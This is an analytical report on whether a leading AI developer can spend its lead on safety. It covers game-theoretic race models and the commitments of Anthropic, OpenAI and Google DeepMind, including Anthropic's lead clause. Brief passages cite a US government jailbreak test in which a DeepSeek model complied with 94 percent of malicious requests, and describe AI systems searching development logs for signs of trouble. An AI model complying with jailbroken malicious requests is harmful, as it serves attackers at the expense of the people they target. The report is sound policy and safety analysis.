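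Computing power matters more once AI research is automated, because the researchers then run on chips. A country with ten times as many chips can run about ten times as many automated researchers of the same kind. Leech considered better automated research as an explanation for Kimi K3's gains but rejected it because Moonshot, the model's developer, lacks the compute. The greater importance of compute favours the United States over China, provided the United States can keep its model weights secure. It gives less of an advantage to any one American company over rivals with similar amounts of compute.

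### Anthropic's "2028" paper

In its May 2026 paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies have the talent, data and energy to compete but not enough chips, and they stay close by using smuggled or rented chips and distillation. More compute allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, so Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to grow into a lasting advantage in AI.

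In the paper's favourable scenario, governments close both routes, and China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, they leave the routes open or relax the controls, and Chinese models are only months behind. China then gains ground by adopting AI quickly at home and selling it cheaply abroad. Anthropic recommends tightening controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres, acting against distillation, and promoting American AI exports.

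Anthropic also argues that a close race would discourage companies and governments from taking safety measures, and it considers Chinese developers less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When the US government tested models with a common jailbreaking method, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

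IFP's estimates suggest that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible. IFP puts the present lead at eight months. Countering distillation would add seven, making 15, and tighter chip controls would add several more. But this total depends on the industry's own estimate of the value of distillation, and on defences that nobody has shown to work. How much tighter controls would widen the compute gap is also unclear. IFP thinks the American advantage could rise from tenfold to well over a hundredfold, while a study that Anthropic cites puts it at only about elevenfold after stronger restrictions. Anthropic would benefit commercially from most of these policies, which is a reason to check its figures but not evidence that they are wrong.

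### Ding's critique

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI). He lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded, starting with the claim that the next two years will decide the competition. He says that since 2017, people in his field have been predicting transformative AI within two years.

Ding's research finds that general-purpose technologies such as electricity take decades to transform economies and armies. He uses this to question Anthropic's claim that a government could field new military AI within weeks. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if their models were equally good. Chinese businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate. He argues that the drawbacks of chip controls matter more if AI takes ten years or more to affect national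 power. The controls may push China to build a chip industry that future controls can't reach, and they may undermine cooperation on safety.

Ding is also not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He quotes Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that when teams' capabilities are private, adding teams makes things worse at low capability but better at high capability. That result is weak evidence here because it is about the number of competitors, not the size of the leader's margin. But Ding is right that Anthropic mostly assumes, rather than demonstrates, that a large lead makes AI safer.

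A reader who admired Ding's book objected that he doesn't take seriously the possibility that AI could improve massively within a few years, and that he dismisses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. Ding does discuss recursive self-improvement briefly. He points to an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product. The three engineers in charge still had to reorganise their work and, for a time, spend every Friday cleaning up. He expects such adjustments to take far longer across a whole economy or army.

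This is a good argument about the use of AI across society, but a company could build a dangerous system without the rest of the economy adopting AI. For spending a lead on safety, the date that matters is when AI can automate AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the Automated Coder, a milestone on the way there, are much closer to Anthropic's window than to Ding's decade. If those forecasts are roughly right, the long-run effects of chip controls on China's industry will mostly come too late to affect this lead. If the forecasts are ten years too early, Ding's objection is much stronger, because the controls could cause the United States to lose its advantage in chips before it has any use for the extra months.

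## When a leader has reason to spend its lead

A company that could pause for six months without losing first place may still serve its own interests better by continuing development. Several researchers have studied this choice with game theory, which works out what each side would do if it pursued its own interests and expected its rivals to do the same. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Nobody has fitted these models to the behaviour of real AI companies, so their numbers illustrate incentives and are not forecasts.

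### The gap and the grudge

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The enmity e measures how much the team dislikes a rival's win. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

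Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by taking slightly less than s − Δ in precautions, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

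With enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 percent chance of disaster. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to it, so it gains nothing by doing so. A gap of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 percent chance of disaster. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader takes complete precautions.

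The gap is measured relative to the delay that complete precautions would cause. If that delay is a year, a gap of 0.5 is six months, and a leader six months ahead can take complete precautions and stay in front. It can do so because the second team is taking precautions too, and would rather lose to a careful leader than win with a system that is likely to fail. At an enmity of 1, this advantage disappears, and the leader can take only precautions that delay it by no more than its lead.

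Halving enmity has the same effect on safety as doubling the gap. Bova, Müller and Harack use this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) to analyse a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profits. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the winner gives away half the prize, and the companies regard the donations as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity then effectively falls to 0.28, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. The promise has to be credible, which is difficult if the winner becomes powerful enough to ignore the courts.

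### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners. For μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these results:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
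| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close, has less reason to take risks. Knowing every team's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams and both μ and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when all capabilities are public and 78 percent when each team knows only its own.

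Adding teams increases the danger when capabilities are public or wholly unknown, but can reduce it when capabilities are private and μ is high, an exception Ding quoted. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

These averages include races in which the leader is well ahead. In the two-team example with public capabilities, the leader has a gap of at least 1 in a quarter of races, and it takes no risk in those. Most of the danger comes from nearly level races. The model also leaves out much of what makes a lead hard to spend, because each team chooses only once, the gap never shrinks, and no team can respond to a rival that slows down.

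### A state that can pause alone

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider two states that must either pause work on superintelligence or race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race. Whether the states pause or race depends on the gap between them and on how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

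If the states are almost level, both race when their fear of catastrophe is low and both pause when it is high. At levels of fear in between, each would pause if it were sure the other would. A clear lead makes a fourth outcome possible, in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The leader has then spent its lead as the strategy recommends, but the world still faces whatever risk the laggard creates.

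Pausing becomes more attractive when winning brings a smaller advantage, and when the states are moderately unsure who could succeed or whether anyone could. The paper treats pausing as all-or-nothing and leaves out slowing down, which would probably suit many leaders better. Two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. However, the paper does not claim that states already fear catastrophe enough for both to pause.

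### The first to market

A company can also lose money by releasing its model late. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026, marked as preliminary) considers two evenly matched firms whose models become better and safer the longer the firms work on them. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, so each wants to release just before the other. They stop moving their releases earlier only when an early release with a large share is worth no more than a late release with a small one.

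One of Qi's examples has quality approach its maximum according to

quality = 1 − e^(−γt)

where t is the development time. If γ is 10 percent a month and firms discount future income by 1 percent a month, a monopolist would wait 24 months and release at 91 percent of full quality. With a rival, and 60 percent of the market for whoever is first, the first release comes after about 7 months at 51 percent quality. If the first firm gets 80 percent of the market, it comes after 2 months at 18 percent.

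Both firms start level in this model, but one can easily be given a head start. The follower still has no reason to release before about the seventh month of its own development, so the leader can wait until just before then. A leader that is six months ahead can therefore work for 13 months and reach 73 percent quality. Each month of lead allows an extra month of development, until at a lead of about 17 months the leader can wait as long as a monopolist. To use its lead this way, the leader has to know how far along its rival is.

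Qi finds that minimum quality standards help but compulsory waiting periods backfire. If firms have to freeze a model when they announce it and then wait three months, they will announce it three months earlier. In Qi's example, quality falls from 51 to 34 percent. This result depends on the freeze, so it doesn't apply to a company that uses the waiting period to find faults and retrain the model.

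### A race against a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (September 2026), gives the most detailed account of a leader that slows down while a follower catches up. In its model, two firms can change their speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk may grow with the distance above the threshold.

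Each firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The paper compares two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, they behave as follows:

- The follower races until it draws level.
- The leader runs on to whatever distance above the threshold is most profitable, which may be zero. It then stops until either the threshold or the follower reaches it. If the threshold arrives first, the leader moves along with it while the follower closes the gap.
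- Once they are level, both firms wait for the threshold and then advance with it. If they are too far above it, waiting would cost too much and they race instead.

Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onwards.

| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | An equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
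| Between the two cutoffs | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

A firm that slows to the threshold's speed gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows too, the firm recovers (1 − g)β of that, because the rival erodes its profits less. Slowing down together is therefore worthwhile at a lower level of danger than slowing down alone. Between those two levels, both firms would prefer to slow down together, but neither can bring that about alone.

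In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research were faster, with g at 0.9, the cutoffs would drop to 0.1 and 0.2. At a constant hazard of 0.3, firms would race when g is 0.5 and pace when g is 0.9. Faster safety research makes racing less dangerous, but it also makes pacing less of a sacrifice, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect matters more.

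### When a bigger lead makes waiting harder

The same example shows why a leader needs to know what the follower will do after catching up. The hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs, and the leader is slightly ahead and right at the threshold. If the follower will join it in pacing, the leader should wait. If the follower will keep racing, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 from waiting until the follower catches up and then racing, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. Waiting lowers the payoff by only 1.5 percent, but a firm that cares only about profit would still race at once.

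A larger lead can make waiting less attractive. The leader waits to bring about a joint slowdown, but this starts only when the follower has caught up, and the leader's advantage shrinks in the meantime. Suppose a lead of 1 is the progress a firm makes by racing for one unit of time. With the example's discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the leader gains by waiting if its lead is below about 0.29 and does better to race forever if its lead is larger. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, the leader waits however large its lead is.

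This is the reverse of the result by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader uses its lead to win with a safer system. Here the leader trades its lead for the follower's restraint, so a company that is far ahead has more to give up and longer to wait for anything in return.

In the model, the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so the model covers slowing down but not moving chips or staff to safety research, which could raise g. The firms also know exactly where the threshold is, which no real developer does. On the other hand, the modelled firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Firms that cared about the harm to everybody else would be more willing to pace, as the paper points out.

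### What rivals cannot see

In another version of the model, a firm's new capabilities stay secret until it deploys them after a fixed delay. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the delay, and above the upper cutoff, it can survive any delay. Between the two, it survives only if the delay is short enough.

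How short the delay must be depends heavily on the danger. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can withstand a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to evaluators who work inside the company. The model may understate this benefit because it assumes that an undeployed AI can't cause a disaster. Real companies use unreleased models in their own research, so secret racing could be dangerous from the start.

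*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, assumes that stopping is permanent and that danger comes only from going further. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by the point where the extra profit from continuing no longer justifies the risk. If firms learn this too slowly, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium. With faster but still imperfect information, both firms may eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop only after confirming that its rival has.

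In that paper's model, each firm also suspects that its rival may never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can make outcomes worse before it improves them, because each firm loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops first. A leader that announced a pause without waiting would avoid this standoff, but it would have to accept the loss if its rival kept going.

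### When shared danger does not deter

In most of these models, greater danger makes firms or states more careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not do so once a race is under way. Let V be the value of winning, D the cost of a catastrophe and p its probability. A simplified version of the argument compares two payoffs:

deploying first: (1 − p)V − pD

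letting the rival deploy first: −pD

The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same whether a developer deploys first or waits, so it cancels out. However large the damage D, the developer therefore deploys first whenever it has any chance of a safe win. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region widens as D grows.

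The catastrophe terms cancel only if the rival will deploy anyway and its system will be just as dangerous. A leader with a year's lead can also wait while nobody deploys anything, and if it uses the time to lower p, the terms no longer cancel. Tan's argument is therefore strongest for two developers that are level and close to deployment, and it gives a leader reason to do its safety work before the follower is ready to deploy. Tan's remedies are to make developers liable for unsafe deployment and to share the prize.

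### Three companies and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies a similar conflict in months and percentages. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, but each company counts only its own losses, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize.

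| Situation | Share for capability research | Length of transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three companies, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

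The figures for three racing companies are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's example, assumed the 50 percent share, and set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose that share. The model adds the comparison with the other cases. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, a common rule still lowers that chance to about 4 percent.

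A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of the contest and π the prize's share of what is at stake. With Gan's values this is

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, the companies would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25 percent. Most of the difference comes from the companies competing for the prize.

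If one company alone cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is only 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve, but it is still large for a single company to bring about.

Spending more on safety without limiting speed also achieves less than doing both. If every company had to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the racing companies would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent.

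The companies in Gan's model start level and keep the same research share throughout, so none of them has a lead to spend. But the model's formula for the prize can be used to calculate how a lead would change the motive to hurry. If a company is level with two rivals, arriving a month earlier improves its odds of winning, which raises its expected payoff by about 2.5 percent. The gain is 2.1 percent for a company a year ahead of both rivals and 0.6 percent for one three years ahead. Leads of a few months, like those between today's leading companies and countries, would hardly weaken the motive.

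### An experiment with people

Human players may not behave as these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

Each player ran a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company one step forward, and an unsafe one moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, but could lose all their earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

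The researchers' two main preregistered predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Players in a 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose it somewhat more often, 64 percent of the time.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their opponents. In the fullest analyses, if a player had just made a safe choice, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the player's odds of switching to unsafe development by 83 to 90 percent. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

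The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent, enough to take an even chance to 57 percent. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.11). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that did not let the effect vary with previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

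The experiment also differs greatly from a real AI race. The stakes were small, and a setback harmed only the winner, so players had no shared catastrophe to avoid. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a follower would hold back for fear of a disaster. It better supports the idea that one player's recklessness encourages recklessness in others. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models that played the same kind of game behaved more extremely than people did.

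### Which conclusions depend on the lead

| Model | Effect of a larger lead | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader takes more precautions | Everybody knows the gap, and it doesn't shrink |
| Roussel and colleagues | The leader may pause alone | The leader fears catastrophe enough |
| Qi, with a head start added | Each month of lead allows another month of work | The leader knows how far along the follower is |
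| Fudenberg and Koh, September | At moderate danger, the leader is less willing to wait | The follower slows down only after catching up |
| Gan, with a head start added | The leader has less reason to hurry, but only slightly less after a year | Arriving earlier still improves the odds of a prize |

The most consistent finding is that developers are more careful when they have less to gain from being first. This holds for enmity, market share and Gan's prize, and sharing the prize is one of Tan's remedies. Reducing the reward for speed also does not require measuring a lead, but it is different from making rivals harmless to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a larger β makes joint pacing easier to sustain because each firm gains more from the other's restraint.

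The two papers disagree about information because their players can do different things with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so a firm that can see its rival slow down has a reason to slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is closer to reality for companies that release models every few months. This is a reason to reveal whether a developer is keeping to a slower pace, even if publishing exact capabilities would make a close race more tense.

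A leader that overestimates its lead may lose it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the leader believes the gap is 0.4, when theft has already cut it to 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. The follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.6, and it prefers that to letting the leader win. The chance of disaster is about 40 percent. If the leader had known the true gap, it would have cut its safety level to 0.4 to keep first place, and the chance of disaster would have been 60 percent. The mistake leaves the leader worse off in this example, but everyone else benefits. This result assumes that the follower is as able as the leader to make its system safe, which many leaders doubt.

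Most of these models predict that two companies that are almost level, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in November 2026, will race if each acts alone. Fudenberg and Koh's September model gives more reason for hope, because neither company would have to give up a large lead before a joint slowdown could begin. Racing would still have to be dangerous enough to be unattractive, and each company would need a way to see quickly whether the other had slowed down.

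## Company commitments that depend on being ahead

Before the pressure to race is at its worst, a company can promise how it will use a lead. Anthropic has made an explicit promise of this kind in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0 of which took effect on 24 February. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can change it.

### The lead clause

An appendix about competitors contains a clause headed "Anthropic in the lead". It has four parts:

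- Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to.
- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one.
- If both are true, Anthropic will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one.
- The obligation lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead".

The clause covers development as well as release, so it could require Anthropic to stop training stronger models. To end the delay, Anthropic would have to argue that neither its users nor anyone who stole its model weights would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a major state. It would need similar arguments about malicious insiders, including its chief executive, and about the model's goals. Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly the fourth of RAND's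 five levels.

Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic recommends these requirements for the whole industry but says it can't commit to following them alone. Under the lead clause, it commits to something close to them for as long as the lead lasts.

Anthropic needs clear evidence before it has to delay, but it can stop delaying as soon as it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also does not specify how long a "significant" lead is. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and its rivals keep up their normal speed. The clause could require a delay of five months if a one-month lead still counts as significant, but only two months if anything under four months is insignificant.

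### What counts as "highly capable"

Under version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic planned to test only for AI research at first, by checking whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

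Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. The lead clause reads the same in version 3.4 as in 3.0, but the definition it depends on has changed twice.

| Version | Effective date in 2026 | Change that matters for the lead clause |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Introduces the clause |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the definition, and states that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |
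| 3.2 | 29 April | None (more power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company) |
| 3.3 | 26 May | None (mostly a new threshold for chemical and biological weapons) |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrows the definition to cases where progress actually accelerates |

The April change clarified that the test means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic (2026) explained that readers could have taken the original wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling the rate of progress is harder, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

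Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the latest text. It gives two ways to cross the threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of progress. The comparison is with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
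- Automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates a doubling with a baseline year that brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, which together are worth a ninefold increase. A year at twice that rate would bring

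(3 × 3)² = 81

times as much.

The July change excludes a case that safety researchers might well worry about. Suppose new ideas became so hard to find that progress without AI would slow to a third of its old rate, but AI tripled it. Progress would look constant, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, although AI would be responsible for two thirds of the progress. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that a constant rate might stay constant. It admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

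### What the clause replaced

Anthropic's earlier promise did not depend on being ahead. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes it as a public commitment, made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. A footnote in later versions said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the default was to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Since version 3.0, that default has applied only in certain competitive situations.

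Anthropic's stated reason is that the danger to the world depends on the combined actions of all developers. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In February, Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Like the general argument for protecting a lead, this reasoning holds only if the rivals are less careful.

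A second clause in the appendix covers rivals that are careful. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed the level of safety of those competitors, and to delay until it can. (A third clause promises a significant effort to copy any major safety improvement that would cost Anthropic no more than it cost a competitor, but does not promise any delay.)

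Once Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one, its obligations therefore depend on the competition:

| Competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| None will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue that risk is contained, or its lead is no longer significant |
| All the close ones are demonstrably careful | To delay until it is at least as careful as they are |
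| At least one close competitor is careless, or the evidence is unclear | No delay |

In the third case, one careless competitor releases Anthropic from any promise to delay, even if all the others are careful. However, if Anthropic judges the risk from the industry to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals would do so anyway, it must report how its models and precautions compare with theirs. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

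### Objections to the clause

The research institute GovAI gives the new policy a qualified welcome in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it points out that the policy's new reports still rely largely on Anthropic's account of itself.

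Self-reporting is a particular problem for the lead clause because Anthropic judges both whether it is ahead and whether its safety argument is strong enough. The company concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and must use its best judgement. It also has an interest in the outcome, since finding that it has no significant lead frees it to continue.

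The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He regards flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. His objection also applies to the lead clause, which Anthropic could withdraw just when it was about to become burdensome. The board can approve a new version of the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic need not publish it before the day it takes effect.

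The second condition is also circular. It requires Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model. If well-resourced states can steal weights, as IFP believes, a Chinese competitor might have such a model almost as soon as Anthropic does. On a strict reading, Anthropic might therefore have to secure its weights before the clause could apply, even though better security is one of the main purposes of the delay. Anthropic could avoid this by reading "develop" to exclude theft, but a stolen model would still end its lead.

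### November 2026

The clause was nearly tested in November, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) tracks the changes in the company's prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, it had said that this model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

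This arguably satisfies the first condition of the lead clause, which covers a model that Anthropic is about to develop, but the filing doesn't say which future models the company has in mind or when it expects them.

The second condition was almost certainly not met. By 17 November, OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic on Epoch's index. OpenAI may still have been further from automating research, but Anthropic needed clear evidence that it was. Later that month, Amodei described American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the clause will rarely apply unless "soon" means weeks.

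Automated research might not change this, because it can widen the capability gap without delaying when a competitor has such a model.

Meeting the threshold still had consequences, because Anthropic's own plans for that point do not depend on what rivals do. None of these plans requires the company to slow down. They include ambitious security research, systematic assessments of its models' alignment, reports reviewed by at least one outside expert, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for signs of trouble.

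### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2018 Charter commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. The commitment was meant to prevent a late race that left no time for safety precautions.

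OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that is ahead could help that leader more than the leader's own restraint would. If its nearest rival joined it, the leader could spend its whole lead over the next rival on safety. But OpenAI would have to agree that the other project shared its values and was careful enough, and direct rivals seldom judge each other so favorably. The trigger also works only if one project is clearly ahead. If two companies are level and both expect to succeed within two years, the Charter has no rule for which should assist the other. OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory when it made the promise, and it now has far more to lose by keeping it.

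The other clauses that depend on what rivals do mainly let companies do less. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Under a looser provision in the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Google's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, because some precautions do little for society unless everybody takes them.

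These are the 2025 wordings, and both companies revise their frameworks from time to time. OpenAI's version is easier to check than Anthropic's lead clause in one respect, because it refers to a public event, a rival's release. But neither 2025 version calls for a company that is ahead to use its lead for safety.

### Steps that do not depend on a lead

In the second part of his essay on pacing, Amodei announced several voluntary measures that Anthropic had taken or would take even though it was not clearly ahead. The largest was a delay to the pretraining of its next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that training would begin in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Lotz said the delay was mainly to give the company time to secure the weights and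 improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, given how close the American companies are. If the typical gap between them is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. The company would probably lose less of its lead than that, since Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

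Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier". The company has also started working with embedded evaluators and paused some model launches. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Amodei presented the measures as first steps towards following the legislation he was proposing, and hoped to formalise them over time.

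He believes that companies can build AI safely, and in the same essay he promised in passing that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This broader promise depends only on what Anthropic believes, not on whether it has a lead.

Amodei argues that Anthropic's record supports trusting it, because it has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that outsiders cannot always tell when circumstances left it no choice. If so, that is a reason to prefer promises that outsiders can check.

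| Promise | When it applies | Who decides | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lead clause | Anthropic has a significant lead in automating AI research | Anthropic | None |
| Anthropic's training delay | The next model only | Anthropic | Six weeks |
| Anthropic's wait before using a model for research | A new model advances the frontier | Anthropic | 14 days |
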